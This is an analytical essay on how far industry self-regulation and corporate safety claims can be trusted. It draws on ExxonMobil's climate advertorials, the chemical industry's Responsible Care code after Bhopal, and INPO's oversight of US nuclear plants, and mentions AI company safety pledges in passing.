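In the 1982 briefing, Exxon staff wrote that there was "no unambiguous scientific evidence that the earth is warming" and that scientists were unlikely to detect a trend before 1995. They stated their doubt honestly and gave a rough date for resolving it. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, concluded that it could detect a human influence. Exxon continued to express doubt in public, even though the evidence had arrived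 about when its own scientists expected it.

An internal Exxon memo from 1988 also provides direct evidence of a strategy. In it, an employee proposed that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect.

### Counting acceptance and doubt in 187 documents

Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, classified every relevant document they could get, to avoid selective quotation, which can make almost any company look two-faced. The 187 documents included 36 "advertorials", paid advertisements written like opinion articles, that ran in the *New York Times* between 1989 and 2004.

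For each document, they recorded whether the writer accepted that climate change was real and human-caused, doubted it, did both or took no position. To allow for the state of the science, they treated doubt that the world was warming as reasonable up to 1990 and doubt that humans were the cause as reasonable up to 1995, the years the IPCC reached those conclusions. One author classified all the documents. Both then independently classified a random sample of 36 and agreed on the overall position 89% of the time.

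| Type of document | Total | Took a position | Accepted human-caused warming | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal papers | 32 | 20 | 80% | Mostly doubt that was reasonable at the time |
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 47 | 83% | 11% mixed, 4% reasonable doubt, 2% doubt |
| Other publications, such as speeches and reports | 47 | 35 | 66% | 17% mixed, 17% doubt |
| Newspaper advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% | 8% mixed, 81% doubt |

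The percentages cover only the documents that took a position. The 80% for internal papers also depends heavily on the allowance for reasonable doubt. Without it, only 17% of those papers simply accepted human-caused warming, while 61% were mixed and 22% expressed only doubt. Exxon's staff usually told managers that warming was likely and that much about it was uncertain, while the advertorials mostly gave readers only the uncertainty.

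The two sets of documents also come from different periods. All but two of the internal papers predate the IPCC's 1990 report, and most of the doubting advertorials came later. This difference doesn't help the company's case, because the evidence had grown stronger in the meantime. In 1997, as governments prepared to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol on cutting emissions, nine advertorials expressed doubt. In one, Mobil told readers that the science was "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action" that could plunge economies into turmoil. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, company scientists published papers that contradicted advertorials from the same year.

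Some of the advertorials also misused evidence. In 2000 ExxonMobil ran one called "Unsettled Science" with a chart of past sea temperatures by the oceanographer Lloyd Keigwin. The data covered only the Sargasso Sea, a region of the Atlantic, and Keigwin called the company's use of them "very misleading". Other advertorials were more balanced. In one from 2002, which the Center for Climate Integrity reproduces, ExxonMobil accepted that the risk of climate change was widely recognised and wrote that doing nothing and "rash action" would both be irresponsible.

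### ExxonMobil's defence

In October 2015, after journalists had published some of its internal papers, ExxonMobil first defended itself by saying that it had openly supported climate science for nearly 40 years, that its scientists had produced more than 50 peer-reviewed publications, and that their views had matched global understanding. It accused activists of having "cherry-picked" statements to suggest that its researchers had reached firm conclusions decades earlier.

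Much of this is true, and Supran and Oreskes agreed that it fairly described the company's scientific and internal documents. *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (Oreskes and Supran, 2017) adds that they had never accused the company of hiding its research. They accused it of telling the public something different from what its scientists were finding. They estimated that a typical scientific paper had tens to hundreds of readers, while the advertorials could reach millions. Journal publications are good evidence that a company's scientists are honest, but they don't show whether its advertisements are accurate.

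ExxonMobil then criticized the study's method. It hired Kimberly Neuendorf, a professor of communication at Cleveland State University, to review the study. Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change* sets out her objections, which the company filed in a Texas court in 2018. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* reported in 2020 that Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice-president, had made some of the same points in the journal that published the study.

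Their strongest objection was that the study had mixed up Exxon and Mobil. The Daily Caller News Foundation, citing a researcher at a group that lobbies for the fossil fuel industry, reported that 25 of the 36 advertorials came out before the two companies merged. Those advertorials were Mobil's, while the internal papers were largely Exxon's, so a disagreement between them would not show that a company had contradicted its own scientists.

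Supran and Oreskes answered this objection in their 2020 paper, *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, by looking at the merged company alone. From 2000 to 2004, 12 of the 16 ExxonMobil advertorials that took a position (75%) expressed doubt. They also cited a 1983 Mobil report as evidence of what Mobil had known. According to the report, a doubling of carbon dioxide could warm the world by about 1.7 to 3.3°C, though with considerable scientific uncertainty. The case against the merged company therefore still holds. The case against Mobil before 1999 rests on fewer documents, though a Mobil employee also helped write a 1995 industry paper that rejected the sceptics' arguments.

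Swarup also objected that the advertorials came from a collection Greenpeace had compiled and were a tiny share of all those Mobil had published. Supran and Oreskes replied that most of Mobil's advertorials had nothing to do with climate. They then searched newspaper archives and examined 1,448 advertisements. For 1989 to 2004, the share expressing doubt was 72%, compared with 81% in the original sample, and across all years it was 51%. The original sample had somewhat exaggerated the pattern, but the pattern remained in the larger one. In most of the advertorials after 2004, the company accepted human-caused warming, but nearly always by implication, such as by discussing ways to cut emissions.

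Neuendorf was right that the people classifying the documents should not have known what the study was testing. Oreskes had said publicly in 2015 that Exxon had "of course" misled the public, and agreement between two authors who share a view can't rule out a shared bias. The best remedy would be to have someone else classify the same documents. The advertorials are short and public, so ExxonMobil could easily have paid someone to do this, but according to Supran and Oreskes it has not disputed how they classified any of them.

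She was also right that the study had no data on how readers reacted. Its conclusion uses "misled" to describe what the company published, not a measured change in anyone's beliefs. The missing data matters for calculating damages in a lawsuit, but much less for deciding how far to trust the company's next statement.

The rest of the argument has been about money and motives. ExxonMobil's web page *Understanding the #ExxonKnew controversy* (2021) described the accusations as a campaign by activists and their funders, many of them connected to the Rockefeller family. The Rockefeller Family Fund did help pay for the 2017 study, and ExxonMobil paid Neuendorf. Both sides had paid support and a stake in the outcome, so the documents are a better guide than either side's account of the other.

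### The American Petroleum Institute's booklet

The gap between private advice and public statements extended beyond one company. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the main US oil industry trade association, commissioned research on carbon dioxide in 1955 and heard a warning about global warming from the physicist Edward Teller in 1959. It commissioned more research from the Stanford Research Institute in 1968 and 1969.

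In February 1980, John Laurmann, a Stanford engineer, told the American Petroleum Institute's task force on carbon dioxide and climate how much warming continued growth in fossil fuel use might cause. He expected a barely noticeable 1°C by about 2005, 2.5°C with major economic consequences by about 2038, and 5°C with globally catastrophic effects by about 2067.

Later that year the API published *Two Energy Futures*, a booklet that made the case for producing more oil, gas and coal. The historian Benjamin Franta, who drew attention to it in 2021, concluded that it gave readers false and misleading information about climate change. The API issued the booklet under its own name, so nobody could mistake it for independent advice. It came out too soon after the briefing for changing science to explain the difference between the two. It is unclear whether the staff who wrote it knew what the task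 force had heard. If they didn't, the API still failed to pass on a serious warning to them while they were reassuring the public.

### The Global Climate Coalition

Businesses formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989, under the auspices of the National Association of Manufacturers, as governments began to discuss limits on greenhouse gases. Its members included oil companies such as Exxon, Mobil, Shell and BP, the large American carmakers, and trade associations for oil, coal and electricity. It lobbied Congress, sent representatives to international climate talks and supplied journalists with material. Its 1997 budget, funded by members' fees, was $1.68 million, a small sum for the industries involved. Many of the same interests also backed a separate advertising campaign against the Kyoto Protocol, which reportedly cost $13 million.

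In public, the coalition said that scientists did not understand the role of greenhouse gases well. In 1995 its own technical advisers drafted a primer on climate science, with help from Mobil staff. They told members that the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect, and for the potential effect of human emissions on climate, was "well established and cannot be denied". They also reviewed the arguments of scientists who rejected mainstream climate science and concluded, according to Supran and Oreskes, that these offered no convincing case against the conventional view.

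The primer became widely known in 2009, when Andrew Revkin reported in the *New York Times* on documents from a lawsuit over car emissions. They included minutes of a meeting at which the coalition agreed to drop the section rebutting the sceptics before approving the primer. William O'Keefe, a former leader of the coalition, told the *Times* that the leadership had not been aware of any gap between its public campaign and its advisers' views. The minutes make that hard to accept of the coalition as a whole, whatever O'Keefe himself knew. The advisers had also written at length about real uncertainties, such as how much warming to expect and how soon. The coalition could have used those uncertainties to argue honestly that drastic cuts were premature.

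The Global Climate Coalition began to lose its largest members in 1997, when BP left. Shell left in 1998 and Ford in December 1999, and DaimlerChrysler, Texaco and General Motors followed within months. In 2000 the coalition reorganised itself as a body for trade associations, so companies could still be represented without appearing as members. It closed in 2002, after President George W. Bush had rejected the Kyoto Protocol, and announced that it had served its purpose.

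The coalition is better described as a trade association than as a front group, though its name was more misleading than the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's. The name did not suggest a link to oil or coal, and a newspaper reader who saw the coalition quoted might have taken it for a scientific or environmental body. But politicians, negotiators and specialist reporters knew that it spoke for industry, and its large members were well enough known for campaigners to press them to leave. It came closer to being a front group after the 2000 reorganisation. The label matters less than the deletion of the section, which would have been just as serious if the coalition's letterhead had listed every member.

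ExxonMobil conceded in 2015 that it had opened itself to criticism by joining "broad coalitions" against what it called ineffective climate policies. It had also funded organisations whose names had even less to do with oil, including the National Black Chamber of Commerce, which declared that no sound science supported the claims of global warming. A grant from an oil company does not make such a body a front group, since it may have other funders and purposes of its own, but readers should know about the grant before treating the organisation as independent.

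### Comparing what different audiences hear

The oil case suggests that readers can test any safety claim by comparing what the company tells its staff, investors, regulators and the public at around the same time about one question, such as whether a product causes a certain harm.

Some differences between a newspaper advertisement and a technical report are innocent, because the advertisement has to be shorter and simpler. But someone who is simplifying usually drops the caveats and keeps the main conclusion. In their advertorials, Mobil and ExxonMobil mostly kept the caveats and left out the conclusion that warming was likely. By the odds rule, a difference that consistently favours a company's sales counts against it much more than a difference in detail, which barely counts at all.

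Omissions can reveal as much as contradictions. In their 2017 study and its update, Supran and Oreskes found 24 documents in which company staff discussed "stranded assets", reserves of oil and gas that might lose their value if governments limited emissions. None of the advertorials mentioned the subject.

Statements to investors and regulators are useful to check because misleading these audiences can bring penalties, so companies tend to choose their words more carefully. A company may also tell them something different from what it tells the public, so a company that misled one audience may not have misled the others. In 2010 Tillerson told Congress that greenhouse gases from industry were a contributing factor in climate change, which was more than ExxonMobil's advertorials had said outright, though he added that no available climate model was competent. New York State sued ExxonMobil,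 alleging that it had misled investors about how it accounted for the cost of future climate rules, but a judge ruled in December 2019 that the state had failed to prove this.

Outsiders can sometimes compare what a company's scientists know with what the company says without leaked memos. Five of the 12 documents in the projection study were scientific publications, and anyone with access to a university library in 1997 could have compared Exxon scientists' papers with that year's advertorials. Leaks and interviews add the views of people who don't publish, such as AI company staff who are reported to be more pessimistic than their employers are in public. Those accounts need more care, because staff disagree with one another and an anonymous pessimist's view may not be the laboratory's. The Exxon documents are stronger evidence because the scientists were reporting to management as part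 of their jobs.

The test also applies to a company's accusers, as ExxonMobil showed in the Texas court. San Mateo County in California had sued oil companies, claiming a 93% chance of a devastating flood before 2050. Legal Newsline reported that in 2014 and 2016 the county had told buyers of its bonds that it could not predict whether sea-level rise or flooding from a major storm would occur. Cautious wording is common in bond documents, and the county may have had better estimates by the time it sued. Still, its account of the risk was more alarming when it was seeking damages than when it was borrowing money.

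## The chemical industry's safety code after Bhopal

Tobacco and oil companies misled people mainly about scientific evidence, whereas chemical companies in Canada and the United States made a promise about their own conduct, in a voluntary code called Responsible Care. Large American plants had to report their toxic emissions to the government whether or not their owners had joined Responsible Care, so researchers could check whether members behaved better than other companies.

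### A reputation that companies shared

On 3 December 1984 methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* puts the death toll at 3,000 to 10,000, and other estimates reach 20,000. Another leak followed at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia.

Bhopal also hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) recounts that Dow Canada had already found that people living within six kilometres of its plants judged Dow itself, while people farther away judged it by the chemical industry as a whole. In the United States, the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. David Buzzelli, a Dow executive, said Bhopal had taught everybody that "if another company had an accident, all of us would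 be hurt".

Share prices suggest he was right. Barnett and King found that an accident at one company hurt the shares of other companies with chemical operations more after Bhopal than before it. They studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that had killed or injured someone, excluding Bhopal itself, and measured how the other companies' shares moved over the next five days.

Companies also feared new laws. The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a one-page statement of good intentions in 1979, but several members balked at signing, partly because their lawyers thought a judge might hold them to it after an accident. Meanwhile, the Canadian government was reviewing its law on toxic substances. A 1984 poll showing wide public distrust, followed by Bhopal, led the association to make signing the statement a condition of membership and then to add detailed rules.

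The main American trade association, then the Chemical Manufacturers Association and now the American Chemistry Council, came next. The council dates the launch to 1988, though members ratified the code only in October 1989. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) reports that one of the association's stated reasons was to avoid costly government intervention. The promise could still be sincere, because a company might cut its pollution to keep regulators away, provided they could tell whether it had.

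### What members had to do, and who checked

American members had to accept ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered neighbours and emergencies, pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, and the handling of chemicals by suppliers and customers. They specified activities but let each company decide what results to aim for. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could comply by phasing out a solvent or by using less office paper.

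Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. At first companies had no deadline, and only a consultant who added up the results knew how any one member was doing. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes how the association tightened the system.

| Year | Change to the American code |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Members could invite a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community, to verify their management systems |
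| 1996 | The association set the end of 1999 as the deadline for every practice, and gave a board committee the names of members that were lagging |
| 1998 | Each member had to set at least one performance goal and report publicly on its progress |
| 2000 | The board decided to rank members on parts of their performance and circulate the ranking among them |

About half the members had gone through the optional verification by July 2000. The verification team checked whether a company had, for example, a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. The company decided who could read the team's report.

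The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never expelled one, though some reportedly resigned under pressure. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains this leniency, because it limits how far competitors may punish one another. But the National Association of Chemical Distributors, which had a similar code, still ended nine companies' memberships when they refused an on-site audit by outsiders. Distributors had a commercial reason to be strict, since the manufacturers that supplied them were demanding proof of safe handling.

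The Canadian association was also somewhat stricter. It gave new members three years to carry out 152 requirements, introduced outside verification in 1994, and asked one company to leave for neglecting its duties to the public. But its members did not always obey the law. In 1995 Tioxide, then a member, received the largest penalty anyone had faced under Canada's federal environmental laws.

### Why falling emissions do not show that the code worked

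The industry could point to real progress in cutting emissions. Canadian members reported cutting their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63% between 1992 and 1999 while increasing production. In the United States, emissions from chemical plants, adjusted for each chemical's toxicity, fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996.

But in those years the Canadian government also made companies report their emissions, ran its own voluntary programme on toxic substances, and set legal targets for some chemicals. Moffet and colleagues therefore gave the code only part of the credit, although outsiders agreed with the association that the code had helped all members make progress, not just the leaders.

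American law changed even more. By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75% of the activities in the original code, up from 13% in 1988, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). A company that was only obeying the law could therefore appear to be keeping a voluntary promise.

To judge the code, one has to estimate what members would have emitted without it. Companies that never joined can provide that estimate, because they faced the same laws and could buy the same technology:

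*estimated effect of the code = change among members − change among similar non-members*

Suppose members cut their emissions by 40% and similar non-members cut theirs by 45%. Members could truthfully advertise the 40%, yet there would be no sign that the code had achieved anything. This comparison requires enough non-members, so it is much harder to make when nearly every large company signs up at once, as most of the leading American AI companies did with the White House pledges.

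### Members against non-members

King and Lenox published the first large comparison in 2000. They used the US government's Toxics Release Inventory to follow 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and recorded how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

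Companies were more likely to join if they were large or well known, if they polluted more than others in their sector, or if their sector was dirtier. After 1990, members improved more slowly relative to their sector than non-members did. Members kept improving at about the same rate as before the code began, while the rest of the industry sped up.

King and Lenox then ran a stricter test that allowed for lasting differences between companies, so it relied on the few that joined or left during the period. In this test, the gap between members and non-members was small enough to be due to chance. King and Lenox concluded that the code had not made members improve faster, but were cautious about saying it had slowed their improvement. Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

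### Allowing for who joined

If dirtier companies are more likely to join, simply comparing members with non-members can mislead in either direction. They may have joined because they found pollution hard to cut and wanted help, which would make the code look less effective than it was. Or they may have joined because they already planned to clean up, in which case the code would get credit for cuts that were coming anyway. Choosing members at random would have avoided this problem, but nobody did that.

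Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of membership from the effect of the sort of company that chooses to join. They used what economists call an instrument, something that makes a company more likely to join but has no direct effect on pollution at the plant being studied. They gave Dow as an example. If local officials press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, the whole company has more reason to join the code. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although the pressure in New Jersey does not directly reduce pollution in Louisiana. The economists could then compare plants whose owners faced stronger or weaker pressure elsewhere. Companies with only one plant had no sister plants to use, so for the full sample the economists relied on other instruments, such as whether a company had belonged to the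 trade association before the code existed.

An early draft of the study covered 2,735 plants and found no clear average effect, with a plausible range from a 2% cut in air pollution per employee to a 12% increase. The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. It found that members' plants emitted 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than equivalent plants of non-members. Emissions across all the plants were falling by about 4% a year, so the difference amounts to roughly four years of progress.

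The method fails if the instrument affects pollution in some other way. For example, Dow's engineers might develop a cleaner process in New Jersey and then install it in Louisiana. Statistical checks in the draft found no such problem, but such checks can't rule it out. The change between the draft and final version is another reason to treat 15.9% as a rough figure. The evidence that the code failed to cut members' pollution is stronger than the evidence that the code increased it, because neither version found an average reduction, and nor did King and Lenox's study.

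### A better result on accidents

The code did better when the same two economists looked at accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies from 1988 to 2001. They counted 304 accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Before any adjustment, members had the worse record, with 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year against 1.12 for non-members.

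This time the instrument was the share of a company's toxic emissions that came under strict federal air rules. A company that had to control those emissions anyway could join the code at little extra cost, but equipment that captures fumes does not prevent falls or tank explosions. With this method, membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%. A second method, which matched members' plants with non-members' plants that had similar recorded characteristics, gave a reduction of only 0.66.

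Both methods favour the code, but the larger estimate is hard to believe. In their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran report that it met only a lenient standard of statistical significance and that they found no clear effect on fatal accidents. The estimate also implies that without the code members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly four times non-members' actual rate. The implied rate is 6.70 for accidents that involved process failures or breaches of rules related to the code. These are a subset of all accidents, so the two figures can't both be right.

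If the code did prevent some accidents without reducing pollution, the reason may be what each costs the company, as Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest. An accident brings lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can prevent many accidents by being attentive. The code required chief executives to sign safety reports and answer to one another at regional meetings, which may have kept their attention on safety. Cutting toxic emissions often takes new equipment, and where the law permits the emissions, the company may get little return on that spending.

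### Bringing in outside auditors

Critics had long blamed self-assessment for the code's weaknesses, and in 2002 the American association announced that outsiders would check every member. From 2005, accredited auditing firms had to inspect each member's headquarters and a sample of its plants, and members had to renew their certification every three years. If the lack of independent checks had been the main weakness, members' emissions should then have begun to fall faster than non-members'.

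In their 2013 draft, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado compared 409 plants owned by members with 526 owned by non-members, before and after the change. Emissions in both groups kept falling at much the same percentage rate, but members had started with higher emissions, so the gap in pounds narrowed. For the version published in 2019, they used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and again found no statistically discernible effect on average. The draft contained hints of a difference in 2009 and 2010, so a slow improvement is possible.

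In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 plants over the same period and also found no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how severe they were.

These results are less surprising because the auditors certified only that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals. A company could pass without reaching any particular level of emissions. By then the law also required most of what the original code had asked for. Independent auditors can stop a company from lying about whether it meets a standard, but the standard may still require little of the company.

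### Free riding and the shelter of a shared name

Each member paid for its own pollution controls, but all of them benefited when the public trusted the industry. That gave every company a reason to let the others do the work, which economists call *free riding*. Expulsion or fines could have discouraged this, but members had little reason to fear either.

A code without penalties may also attract the companies with the worst records, because they have the most to gain from a respectable label. This is called *adverse selection*. King and Lenox's finding that dirtier companies joined more often fits this explanation, but poor performers may also have joined because they had the most to learn from the others. Either way, membership was weak evidence that a plant was dirtier than its neighbours.

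If each company had responded to Bhopal in its own way, outsiders could have compared the responses and put pressure on the companies that did least. Under the code, companies all made the same promise under the same name, which made them harder to tell apart. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen", and add that after an accident a member could cite the code as evidence that it had not been negligent.

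The code seems to have protected the industry's reputation during years when it was not reducing members' pollution. Barnett and King found that once the code existed, an accident at one company hurt other chemical companies' share prices less than it had in the years just after Bhopal. Investors' memories of Bhopal may have faded by then, but that doesn't explain as easily why accidents at members' plants, in particular, did less harm to the rest of the industry. A trade association can repair an industry's reputation by changing what people think, which would not work for a depleted fishery.

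The industry's Canadian association opposed some of the stronger powers the government wanted in a new environmental law, and increasingly cited Responsible Care as a reason not to regulate its members. Michael Givel, who studied confidential papers from the American association, argued that the whole code was a publicity effort to stave off regulation (cited in Gamper-Rabindran and Finger).

That verdict does not fit every company. Nash describes interviews from 1995 at 16 mid-sized American members. Some said the code had changed little beyond their paperwork, and some used it mainly for promotion. At others, senior managers took charge and spent heavily on it. All 16 had begun to check how safely their carriers handled chemicals, and said they now demanded much more of their distributors. The interviews included no non-members for comparison, but the distributors' own strict code suggests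 that manufacturers did put pressure on them. A manufacturer could penalize a careless distributor by ending business with it, without needing its competitors to act.

King and Lenox suggested that a voluntary code may need penalties from outsiders who know enough to judge each company. They pointed to the American nuclear industry's scheme, which a government regulator backed.

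## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island: self-regulation with penalties

American nuclear power has the best-known scheme of industry self-regulation. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities founded in 1979 and still fund, inspects and grades their plants. Unlike the chemical industry's Responsible Care code, the scheme included ways to make poor performance expensive.

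### Why one accident threatened every operator

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators made a similar mistake but caught it in time. Nobody had given Three Mile Island a clear warning about that incident.

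The accident released little radiation, but it hurt utilities that had nothing to do with it. In a set of slides titled *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), James Ellis, a former head of INPO, counted 237 American plants ordered between 1965 and 1978 and 97 cancelled. The accident explains only some of the cancellations, because rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand had already led utilities to start cancelling orders. Still, a utility could not protect itself by running its own plant well if voters and regulators lost faith in nuclear power altogether. The standard history of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from this predicament. Chemical companies faced much the same predicament after Bhopal, but their code did little to stop free riding.

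Utility executives began planning a joint safety body within weeks of the accident. That autumn the presidential commission on the accident told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) opened in December. According to Ellis, one strong leader, William Lee of Duke Power, drove the effort. Ellis also says utilities received an ultimatum to join, and all of them did.

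### Inspections, grades and insurance

*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, gives the fullest short description of INPO's methods. The commission considered whether oil drillers could copy them. In the period the chapter covers, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites.

INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third were experts from other utilities who joined for that one inspection. They studied the plant's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks on site, where they watched operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they were inspecting. It avoided checklists because they encourage managers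 to tick boxes.

INPO then graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Every November its president took the 26 chief executives into a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot, and a 5 meant a shutdown. At the dinner for all conference guests, INPO named only the plants that had earned a 1.

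The grades also affected what utilities paid for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its customers, covers their losses from damage, decontamination and lost power. NEIL's staff could read the grades at INPO's office, and NEIL charged highly rated sites less. A utility that left INPO would have had to show NEIL that its new oversight was equally good, and NEIL's board would probably have discussed ending the utility's cover. No utility has tried to leave. NEIL can also bill its members for large extra premiums after a loss, according to the credit rating agency AM Best, so a careful utility may have to help pay for a careless one's accident.

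NEIL's policies protect plant owners, not the people who live nearby. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the industry must pay the public for radiation damage. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) points out that this cap does not limit the harm itself.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, backs up INPO's oversight. It inspects plants itself and can order them to close. INPO meets with the NRC four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants.

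### Peach Bottom

INPO's reputation for toughness rests largely on what happened at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a confidential letter to a committee of the company's board in January 1988. The company's president, John Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC and accepted in a note that senior management had responded inadequately.

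INPO found declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later it gave the plant a 5, and Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". In late 1986 the grade improved to 4. The plant kept running throughout this period, so a 5 evidently did not yet mean a shutdown.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after learning that operators slept on shift. In company interviews, staff described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

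*Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown, but Pate's own chronology does not support this. He wrote that six General Electric engineers, whom Philadelphia Electric had hired to make its operators more professional, reported the operators to the NRC after complaining to managers without success. In *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988), Stello, the NRC's executive director, likewise traces the order to information that the agency's investigators had confirmed.

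INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. The company drew up a recovery plan that mostly blamed the operators. In August, INPO told the board committee that the company's basic approach to running nuclear plants had not changed, and after another inspection in September it gave Peach Bottom a second rating of 5. In his January letter, Pate called the staff's behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He held headquarters responsible and said that nobody there seemed to have faced consequences. He also said INPO was asking the company to show the letter to NEIL, to the utilities that owned shares in the plant, and to the head of the NRC.

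Austin resigned on 3 February, according to *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, compiled by the campaign group TMI-Alert. On 7 March the company announced that its chief executive, James Everett, would retire in April, according to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988). INPO had no power to dismiss either man, but the closure was costing about $5 million a month in replacement electricity, and the plant could not restart without the NRC's approval. The NRC also imposed a $1.25 million fine, about the cost of a week's replacement electricity. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that the fine was the largest in the agency's history.

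INPO's private criticism had therefore failed for more than two years. It helped remove the executives only when the company was already losing money and people with power over the company were about to read the criticism too.

### How much safer plants became, and why

Ellis summed up the industry's improvement in three figures. He did not label them, but they match the industry's standard performance measures. Since about 1980, the share of its maximum output that the typical reactor could deliver had risen from 63% to 92%, and its automatic emergency shutdowns had fallen from seven a year to none. Workers' collective radiation dose had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level.

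These figures describe day-to-day plant performance, which is related to the risk of a meltdown but doesn't measure it. The United States has had no accident like Three Mile Island since 1979, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because about 100 reactors running for 45 years amount to only 4,500 reactor-years. By a standard rule of thumb, having no accidents in that time rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 3 in 4,500, or 1 per 1,500 reactor-years. At that rate, 100 reactors would have an accident every 15 years on average.

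INPO's share of the improvement is even harder to determine. After 1979 the NRC tightened its own rules on training, control rooms and emergency plans, and operators gained decades of experience. They also had money at stake. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes an INPO executive's estimate that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Because every nuclear utility joined INPO, researchers can't compare members with non-members, which they could do for Responsible Care. Camacho mentions a 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, but those results depend on the model's assumptions about everything else that was changing.

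People who have seen both systems rate INPO highly. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho that its reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But Nieh has a reason to praise INPO, because the NRC plans to inspect plants less often and he has defended such plans by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Peach Bottom suggests that relying more on INPO could go wrong, since its criticism had little effect there until the regulator closed the plant.

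### What INPO missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found a hole in the top of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel liner less than half an inch thick still held back the pressurised water. If the liner had burst, the reactor would have started losing coolant.

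The corrosion had taken years, long enough for INPO's inspectors to have visited while it was under way. The NRC did no better, since it had wanted the plant to check for cracked nozzles by the end of 2001 but let it keep running until February 2002. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, later paid the NRC a $5.45 million fine. In 2006 it paid another $28 million to avoid prosecution and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC.

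The near miss shows that a plant can earn good grades and insurance discounts, face peer pressure, and still be dangerous, with managers who ignore warning signs. But one near miss in more than two decades does not show that INPO was useless. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has faulted both INPO and the NRC for inspecting some plants too gently and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

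A close-knit industry can also agree to keep quiet. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's governance of nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

### Secret grades

INPO kept its grades from the public and removed plants' names from the lessons it circulated among them. It had an honest reason for this, though the secrecy might look like bad faith to someone who has just read about the tobacco companies. Staff are more likely to admit mistakes to an inspector if their words will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and a chief executive is more likely to accept a harsh grade if it stays private.

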